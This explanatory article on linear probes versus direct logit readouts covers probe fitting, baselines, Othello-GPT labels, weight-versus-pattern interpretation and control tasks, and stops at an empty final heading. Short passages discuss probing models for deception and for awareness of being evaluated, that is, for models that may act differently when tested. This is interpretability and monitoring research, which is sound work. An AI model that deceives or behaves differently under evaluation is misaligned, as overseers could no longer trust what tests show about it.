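# Linear probes and direct readouts: how to tell what a neural network has learned

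## What a probe and a direct readout each measure

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A direct readout scores the same activations with the network's own output weights and needs little training or none. Researchers use both to judge what a network has learned, but the two methods often disagree.

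The words "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave this prompt to a checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, saved after 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. They took the vector that the model computed at the end of the prompt and multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which turns the vector into a score for every word. "Is" scored higher than "are". When they multiplied the same vector by the finished model's output matrix, "are" scored higher. They picked this one sentence to show that a prediction depends on the matrix. A linear probe uses neither matrix and instead learns from labelled examples to tell singular subjects from plural ones. On simple sentences of this kind, a probe reached 97% accuracy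 as early as step 512, when the model's own matrix gave the right verb the higher score only half the time, which is chance.

### Layers, activations and logits

Pythia is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which in Pythia-1B is a list of 2,048 numbers. The lecture slides in CS 221M's *Probes inspecting the inner workings of neural networks* illustrate this with the prompt "the Eiffel Tower is in", showing a row of numbers beneath the words and "Paris" as the output. Nobody assigned any of those numbers the meaning "monument" or "French". If the vector encodes such facts, the encoding came from training, and a researcher has to work out how to read it.

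Between the first vector and the output lies a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

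`h[layer] = h[layer − 1] + attention output + MLP output`

The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, which many papers call a hidden state. Because each layer adds to the stream, what an early layer wrote can remain there through later layers that don't use it. The vector also has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output matrix to an activation from the middle of the network and read the resulting scores. The logit lens and related methods are based on this idea.

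After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix). In Pythia-1B, this matrix has 50,304 rows of 2,048 numbers, one row for each entry in the vocabulary. Each row is its token's output direction. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the rescaled vector and the token's row, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is the token's logit. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the unembedding matrix along with the rest of the model, so the matrices at steps 1,000 and 143,000 could rank "is" and "are" differently.

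### The two formulas

Written out, a probe and a readout look much alike. In both, h is the activation.

| | Linear probe | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | `sigmoid(w · h + b)` | `w_token · h` |
| Where w comes from | The researcher fits it to labelled examples | The model's unembedding matrix supplies it |
| Result | Probability that the property is present | Logit of one token |

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is an offset that shifts the point at which the probe's prediction changes. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one vector w per value and uses a softmax instead of the sigmoid. Training the probe does not change the network's weights.

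The resemblance is exact when the model has only two possible answers. Subtracting the logit for "is" from the logit for "are" gives the margin, `(w_are − w_is) · h`, which is positive when "are" has the higher logit. If the softmax runs over those two tokens alone, the probability of "are" is the sigmoid of that margin. A two-way readout is therefore a linear probe whose direction is the difference between two output rows and whose offset is zero, because Pythia's output layer has no offsets. When a probe succeeds and the readout fails on the same activation, either the readout's direction doesn't capture the property or its cut-off is in the wrong place.

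A probe can find a direction that the readout ignores. Suppose the last-layer activation is (1, 3) for every plural subject and (−1, 3) for every singular one. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 classifies every sentence correctly. Suppose also that the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0, −1). The readout then multiplies the first number, the only one that distinguishes plural from singular, by zero. The margin is −3 for every sentence, so the model always answers "is".

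### Where probing came from

Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, identifies two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the earliest examples of probing. These researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors of single words. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the same idea for image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network, called these classifiers probes, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Just as a thermometer should not heat the room, training a probe must not alter the network.

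Alain and Bengio asked how well a flat, or linear, boundary can separate the activations of different classes at each layer. Classification gets easier with depth, even though no layer can hold more information about the correct class than the layer before it. This limit, known as the data processing inequality, applies because each layer computes its output only from the previous one. Alain and Bengio explained that the layers change the form of the information. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same picture file as code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion quickly. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so training pushes the network to arrange the classes so that a linear boundary can separate them.

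Measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, fit that account. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error then fell at nearly every step, to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% about halfway through, and 31% after the last block. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network now trained, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half, which the training loss alone would not have revealed.

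A probe can score highly on a network that has learned nothing. In one experiment, moving the probe from the input to later layers of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The random layers had rearranged the pixels in a way that suited a linear classifier. A probe score therefore needs a baseline from an untrained network. Researchers later added other checks, such as control tasks with random labels that only the probe itself can learn.

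Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the classes that their networks were training to predict, but they pointed out that a probe can test whether any part of a model holds information about any factor. Most later work probed for such other factors, including parts of speech, sentence structure and the truth of a statement. This made probing far more versatile, but it also made it less certain that the model uses what the probe finds. A network that sorts images can clearly use features that separate its own classes, but it may not use a property that a researcher chose.

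### Decodable, expressed, used

A property is **decodable** from an activation if a trained probe can predict it on examples outside the probe's training set. It is **expressed** if the model's own readout favours the correct answer. It is **used** if changing how the activation represents the property changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Terms vary from paper to paper. He et al. write "available" for decodable and "natively expressed" for expressed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model "knows" a property to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the activations, but "knows" implies more than a probe measures.

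Many studies report decodability as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", so a model can rank examples well and still answer wrongly because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the activation equals Z, and the model's two logits are 0 for the answer "0" and Z − 2 for the answer "1". The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activation is always right, but so is a classifier that uses only the logits, because the second logit depends on Z. A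 probe that is more accurate than the model's answer therefore doesn't prove that information was lost between the activation and the logits.

Villuri and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement in a real language model, the small Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half were valid, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe on its activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data. Ranking the conclusions by the model's own margin between YES and NO, without a probe, gave an AUROC of 0.89. Valid conclusions tended to get larger margins, but the model still answered YES to the invalid ones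 because the whole distribution lay 4.6 standard deviations to the YES side.

*Inside-Out* (2025) calls this kind of gap "hidden knowledge", meaning factual knowledge that a model encodes internally but doesn't express in its outputs. In the extreme cases it describes, a correct answer counts as perfectly known but almost never appears among 1,000 sampled answers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists other properties that probes have recovered from the residual stream beyond the next-token prediction, including a sentence's grammatical structure and the right answer to a question that the model got wrong.

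None of these results shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov attributes this problem to the procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the model and the model's own task plays no part after it has supplied the activations. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. They found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

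A researcher has to change the activation to test whether the model uses the information in it. In ablation, the researcher removes a direction from the activation and records how the output changes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) writes the removal as `h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ`, where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length one. Steering adds a direction v to the activation, `h′ = h + αv`, where α sets how strongly the addition pushes the model towards some behaviour. In the two-number example above, ablating the probe's direction turns both (1, 3) and (−1, 3) into (0, 3). The margin stays at −3 and the model's answer does not change, so the model did not use subject number there, even though a probe could decode it.

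A readout can also express a property that the model doesn't use. Suppose every noun in a grammar test matches the subject in number, as in "The keys to the cabinets". A model that goes only by the nearest noun would always favour the right verb. Its readout would express the subject's number correctly throughout the test, but ablating the representation of that number wouldn't change its answers. Sentences whose nouns differ in number, such as "The keys to the cabinet", are included to rule this out.

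*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts the objects in an image and found a gap between what a probe could decode and what the model used. Such a model cuts the image into patches, each with its own activation, and gathers the information for its answer at one extra position, the CLS token. In the final layers, a probe could accurately decode the count from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the output, apparently because attention had stopped carrying their information to the CLS token. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from the object patches, but they did influence the output. The paper's tentative explanation is that the prediction depends at first on local information about single objects, before any patch holds the total. Looking for the mechanism where the probe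 was most accurate would have led to the wrong layers.

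## Training a linear probe and interpreting its weights

Before training a probe, a researcher has to define the property precisely enough to label every example without looking at the activations. For subject number, the label comes from the grammar of the sentence. For other properties, it has to come from an experiment. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, asked whether activations from partway through a model's reasoning already hold what it needs to answer a question. Many language models answer hard questions more accurately if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas recorded the activation at every token of such a chain. They then copied each activation into a second run, a technique called patching, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately.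 They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a probe to predict the label from the activation alone.

### From labelled examples to a score

The researcher then chooses which layers of the network to probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose three late layers in each of two similar-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers and about eight billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained a separate probe on each layer for each of 25 reasoning tasks.

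Mehrafarin and Konstas's 9,120 questions gave 1.77 million activations per layer in Llama, but activations from the same chain are very similar. Under a random split, nearly every chain would have activations in both the training and test sets, and a probe could score well by recognising the question. They therefore divided the questions, rather than the individual activations, into five groups called folds. They trained on four folds, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set once. Other related items, such as two sentences that differ by a single word, should also be kept on the same side of the split.

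Only 17% of the Llama activations were recovering, so a probe that always predicted "failed" would be right 83% of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas randomly dropped failed activations from the training folds until the two classes were equal in size. They kept every activation in the test folds and reported AUROC, which is 0.5 (chance level) for a constant prediction.

They also standardised the activations, because some entries vary far more than others. They subtracted each entry's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They computed both statistics on the training set alone and used the same values to rescale the test activations. Computing them on all the data would have let the test set influence the probe.

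Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise a loss. With y = 1 for recovering, y = 0 for failed, and p = sigmoid(w · h + b), the loss is

`−average[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (α/2) ‖w‖²`

The first part grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose α from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000 without using the test fold. For each value, they trained the probe on three of the four training folds and scored it on the fourth, repeating this until each fold had been used once for scoring. They then refitted the probe on all four folds, using the α with the best average score.

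If the property is a number, the probe is a regression. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), the probe estimates how many times a given symbol has appeared in the input so far. It has no sigmoid and is fitted by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the mean squared error plus 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights.

On unseen questions, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes reached an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama, with individual tasks between 0.71 and 0.92. In Qwen the average was 0.80, with tasks between 0.52 and 0.93. When the fit was repeated on different folds, the AUROC for a typical task varied with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Llama's average was 0.819 at layer 27, 0.836 at layer 29 and 0.838 at layer 31, while Qwen's was practically the same at all three layers. Many papers report only the best layer. If the researcher picks that layer by its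 test score, the reported figure is somewhat too high, because some layer will do well by luck. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this.

A probe that scores well on unseen questions may not do so on new kinds of question. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each probe to the other 24 tasks, the average AUROC fell to 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen. They also trained control probes on altered labels to find out how much of the score came from information about an activation's position in the chain.

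### Choosing the token position

A property may be readable at some tokens but not others. The teaching page *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes* suggests reading the truth of a statement at its final full stop, because the model hasn't processed the whole claim before then. For deception, it recommends the tokens of the model's reply, since the label describes how the model is answering. Signs that a request is dangerous may be spread over the entire request, so the page combines activations from all of it. It describes each choice of tokens as a hypothesis about where the property is.

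Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that much can depend on this hypothesis. They tested whether six models internally distinguish being evaluated from being used by an ordinary person. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting a task once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an evaluator. The probe's direction was the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token. They then scored 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples.

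In all six models, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. In Nemotron3-49B, it was about 0.8 in the first few layers and then stayed near 0.5 through the rest of the network. Anyone who had probed only a middle layer at the last token would have concluded that this model doesn't make the distinction. Heidari and colleagues therefore also averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in the prompt. From the middle layers onward, the averaged score had an AUROC of about 0.3, so it separated the two sets but tended to rank them in the wrong order.

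Reversing the sign would turn 0.3 into 0.7, but a researcher can only know to do that after seeing labelled test data, and the sign wasn't stable. The two groups were the other way round on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two other benchmarks that Heidari and colleagues had used to set the probe's cut-off. So the middle layers hold something that distinguishes MASK prompts from conversations, but it is less clear that this is a general representation of being tested. Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal over more tokens, but they did not test this.

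Even if a property can be decoded at two positions, the same probe may not work at both. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between the system prompt, which a developer writes, and the user's message. For example, the system prompt might ask for JSON while the user asks for plain prose. Their probes predicted which instruction the model would follow. In two models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes did well at the position where they were trained. But a probe trained at the end of the system prompt was right only 47% to 53% of the time at other positions, and probes trained at other positions did no better at the end of the system prompt.

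For networks that process the same input repeatedly, a third choice is which round to probe. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, probed a small network that works on a Sudoku puzzle over 16 rounds. Probes could tell from the start which cells the puzzle had filled in. Accuracy at detecting whether the network's current solution broke a rule rose gradually, to about 90% in the last round, but removing the probe's directions affected the network's answers no more than removing random directions.

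### Choosing the label

A probe can also fail because the researcher describes the property differently from how the network represents it. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the move lists of 20 million Othello games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose. The network's input contained only the names of squares, such as A4, and it learned to predict legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it kept track of the board.

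Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares at the best layer and 23.1% at the worst. Linear probes on an untrained network did only slightly worse, with errors on 27% to 29% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer, which can learn curved boundaries, brought the error down to 1.7%. On the untrained network, these probes were still wrong on at least 25% of squares, so the extra flexibility alone did not explain the improvement. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

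Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine", for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was, and "yours", for the opponent's discs. With these labels, a linear probe could predict the state of the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in Li and colleagues | Lowest error in Nanda and colleagues |
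|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The two papers split their data differently. Li and colleagues randomly assigned pairs of activations and squares to training and validation, so positions from one game could appear in both sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games. The contrast between the two sets of labels also appears within the second paper, so it doesn't depend on this difference.

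Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose the activation holds m along one direction and t along another. Black discs then lie at (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute m × t, which is why it succeeded. A linear probe would also have worked if Li and colleagues had trained it on black's turns alone, since "mine" and "black" are then the same label.

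The linear probes' error rates fit this account. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares, which lies between the two measured error rates. The black/white probe had probably learned little more than to tell empty squares from occupied ones.

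*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the linear board-probe experiments on smaller versions of the network. The probes were again more accurate in deeper layers. Even a one-layer network had a linear representation of the board, though it did not use that representation to choose moves.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, because it rules out only one kind of classifier, for one label, at one layer and position. Mehrafarin and Konstas's lowest score was an AUROC of 0.52, for the Qwen probe on Causal Judgement, a set of questions about what caused an event. Yet for any single question, the recovering and failed activations must differ, because patching one kind gives the right answer and patching the other doesn't, with the same model and prompt. A linear probe needs one direction that works for every question, but the difference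 may point in a different direction for each question, or it may not be linear.

### Three ways to fit a direction

Logistic regression, the method above, is the most common way to fit a probe. Two other methods use the mean activation of each class, written μ₊ for the positive examples and μ₋ for the negative ones. The within-class covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each entry of the activations varies within a class and which entries vary together.

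| Method | Direction w | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | `μ₊ − μ₋` | The two averages |
| Linear discriminant analysis | `Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)` | The two averages and the variation within each class |
| Logistic regression | The w with the lowest loss | Every example, especially those near or beyond the boundary |

The first two place the cut-off halfway between the projected class means when the classes are equally common.

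The difference of means needs little data. Heidari and colleagues used it with 16 pairs of prompts, which would be far too few to estimate Σ, since that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Researchers who have enough data for linear discriminant analysis still usually add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible.

The factor Σ⁻¹ can change the direction a lot. Suppose the class means differ by 3 on the first entry and by 0.1 on the second, and the variances within each class are 9 and 0.001. The difference of means is (3, 0.1), which is almost entirely the first entry. But the standard deviation of that entry is 3, so the classes overlap heavily on it. On the second entry, the gap is smaller but more than three standard deviations wide. Linear discriminant analysis divides each gap by that entry's variance and gets (0.33, 100),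 which is almost entirely the second entry. If the activations follow normal distributions, the difference of means classifies 69% of examples correctly, and the discriminant direction classifies 95% correctly. The cosine between the two directions is 0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular.

Logistic regression usually finds a direction between the difference of means and the discriminant direction. With classes of equal size and a very large penalty α, it approaches the difference of means. With a small penalty, plenty of data and normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix, it approaches the discriminant direction.

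### Why the weights point away from the signal

A successful probe's weight vector need not be the direction in which the network encodes the property. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained why, using classifiers trained on brain recordings. Their opening example is a surgeon who needs to know where a brain process originates in order to decide where to remove tissue. A classifier's weights could mislead the surgeon because they can be large at sensors that don't pick up the process at all. The argument is mathematical, so it applies equally to the activations of a neural network.

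Two dimensions are enough to show it. Let s be the property, either +1 or −1, and suppose the network writes it along (1, 0). Let n be strong noise that affects both entries equally, so that it lies along (1, 1). The activation is

`h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1) = (s + n, n)`

If n has a standard deviation of 3, the first entry alone gives the right sign only 63% of the time. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise and leaves s. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), which classify every example correctly. They form an angle of 45 degrees with (1, 0), the direction of the signal. The second entry contains no information about s, but its weight is as large as the first entry's because it is used to cancel the noise.

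Someone who read (1, −1) as the network's encoding would wrongly conclude that the property raises the first entry and lowers the second. Adding this vector to the activation would also change the second entry, which the property does not affect.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, s has a variance of 1 and n a variance of 9, so the calculation is

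`a = Cov(h) w = [[10, 9], [9, 9]] (1, −1) = (1, 0)`

Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations gives a pattern that recovers the direction of the signal. The weights are used to extract the property from an activation, while the pattern shows how the activation changes when the property changes. For linear discriminant analysis, this conversion always gives the direction of the difference of means, because multiplying by the covariance undoes the factor Σ⁻¹ in the weights. Neuroscientists still use the method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts the weights of its decoders before comparing brain regions, because the raw weights can be nonzero for sources that carry no relevant signal.

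Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap in language models by comparing the weight vector, the activation pattern and the difference of class means for each of their 150 probes. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also depended more on the particular training questions than the patterns did. Among the five versions of each probe, one from each fold, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, against 0.99 for the patterns.

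Balp-Straffon and colleagues found even larger differences between methods. They ran all three on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token before the model's reply and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.81 | 14 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |

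They then compared the directions that the methods found at the same layer. Averaged over layers and ignoring sign, the cosine was 0.02 between the difference of means and the discriminant direction, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the discriminant direction. This model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size have an average cosine of about 0.01, so the difference of means and the discriminant direction were almost as unrelated as two random directions. The same ordering of methods appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

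A flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction, so the three directions can't literally be perpendicular to the same boundary between the classes, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them that way. The three probes have different boundaries, and some separate the classes better than others. A classifier given only the identity of the instructions and prompt templates, and no activations, already reached 0.80, so the difference of means added almost nothing. The discriminant direction added a lot, but it steered the model poorly.

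A researcher who only wants to detect a property can pick whichever method scores best on held-out data. For describing how the network represents the property, the pattern and the difference of means are better guides than the weights, but they also include everything else that differs on average between the two classes. Suppose that n in the two-dimensional example now averages 0.5 when s is +1 and −0.5 when s is −1. The class means are then (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and their difference points along (3, 1), about 18 degrees away from the signal. Similarly, if the plural sentences in a grammar dataset were also longer than the singular ones, the difference of means would mix subject number with sentence length.

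## Checking whether the probe learned the task by itself

A probe can score well because the network has arranged its activations according to the property, or because the probe learned during training which labels go with which activations. Even a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, can memorise a great deal in a space of several thousand dimensions.

### How many labellings a linear boundary can fit

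In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a linear boundary can divide n points into two classes. In d dimensions, the number is

`2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]`

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. The points have to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. Three points have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and in a plane the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a straight line can produce them all. Four points have 16 labellings, but the formula gives only 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

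A linear probe can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. Training sets d weights and an offset, which gives d + 1 unknowns. Each example adds one equation, either w · h + b = 1 or w · h + b = −1, and for such points a solution exists whenever there are no more equations than unknowns.

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. A researcher could label 1,000 examples by tossing a coin and still train a probe that gets every one right. Perfect training accuracy at this size is therefore no evidence that the model has learned the task. Even with 8,194 examples, a linear probe can fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

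Probes with hidden layers can fit even more than linear probes can. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm the researcher chooses.

### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

The coin-toss probe is only 50% accurate on a test set, which shows that it memorised its training examples. But a test set can't detect memorisation of things that also appear in the training set, and in language most things recur. If a probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech, words such as "the", "said" and "company" will occur in both sets even when no sentence does.

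A probe trained to tag parts of speech could learn a table that lists a tag for each word. To use the table, the probe only has to identify the word from the activation, which is usually easy because the network computed the activation from that word. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the table would give the right tag for most of the test set even if the network had no representation of parts of speech.

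### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by this kind of memorising. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads each sentence in both directions and has two layers above its word vectors. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus that marks every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They built the control task as follows:

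1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Give each word one of the 45 tags at random. Draw common tags more often than rare ones, so that the control task has about the same mix of labels as the real one.
3. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag. If "run" drew "preposition", it counts as a preposition in "a long run" and in "they run", in the training set and the test set alike.
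4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo could not have learned from its training that "run" is a preposition, so the probe has to learn these word-label assignments itself. The probe can do no better than guessing on words missing from its training set, which limits the score it can reach.

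| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

(The paper's table gives the small hidden layer 10 units, though one sentence in its text says 45.)

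The five probes score within 0.3 points of one another on the real tags but almost 30 points apart on the random tags. A probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. It could have memorised those tags word by word, though this doesn't prove that it did. The linear probe scored almost as well and is much less able to memorise, so its result is more informative.

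Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. It could do this because the control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, and a small number of common words make up much of any text. The probe could not have fitted an arbitrary tag for each occurrence, because the training set has nearly 40,000 sentences and therefore many more words than an ELMo vector has entries.

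Hewitt and Liang also tested ways of restraining a probe. The most popular at the time was dropout, which sets random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers to zero during training. Moderate dropout lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer probes from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4. Smaller hidden layers, a penalty on large weights, and training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences all worked better. None of these methods worked over a wide range of settings, so the researcher has to search for a good one.

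The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. Probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the corpus labels it singular. Linear probes made that mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden layer combined two separate signals, one for plural endings and one for proper names, into a distinction that isn't present in ELMo itself.

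Selectivity can be negative. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. The control version randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. On this task the hidden layer did improve real accuracy, by 3.3 points, but selectivity fell from 6.6 points to −0.7, and a researcher has to weigh the gain against the loss.

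### Comparing layers

Several earlier studies found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. However, selectivity is higher for the second layer, so the difference in accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The table shows results for linear probes only.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
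|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily tell from it which word it is looking at. This helps the probe predict both the random tags and the real ones. The first layer's lead of 0.6 points may come from word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative explanation and don't claim that the second layer is better.

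The paper says that every probe was more selective on the second layer in both tasks, but its results include an exception. On grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe was less selective on the second layer than on the first (6.2 versus 6.7) and also less accurate (84.5% versus 89.7%).

### Probing untrained networks

A control task uses the same network with different labels. An older check, which Alain and Bengio used on handwritten digits, uses the same probe and the original labels on a network with random weights.

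Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared probes on trained and untrained networks of the same type as ELMo. Hewitt and Liang report that the probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from the untrained networks as from the trained ones. The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data. They also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and these did best on untrained networks. An untrained network largely preserves the identity of the words, so a probe with enough data can learn which tag goes with each word. A probe with little data sees too few of the words to do this well.

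The first row of the table above is a baseline of this kind. Its selectivity is more than 10 points lower than that of ELMo's second layer, although its accuracy, 96.3%, is only 0.3 points lower. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned. The accuracies alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

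The accuracy of an untrained baseline depends on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reset every weight in GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, and a linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The two studies also used different corpora and training schedules, so the resets don't explain the whole difference between their baselines. Researchers who report an untrained baseline should still state which weights they randomised.

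### An objection to control tasks

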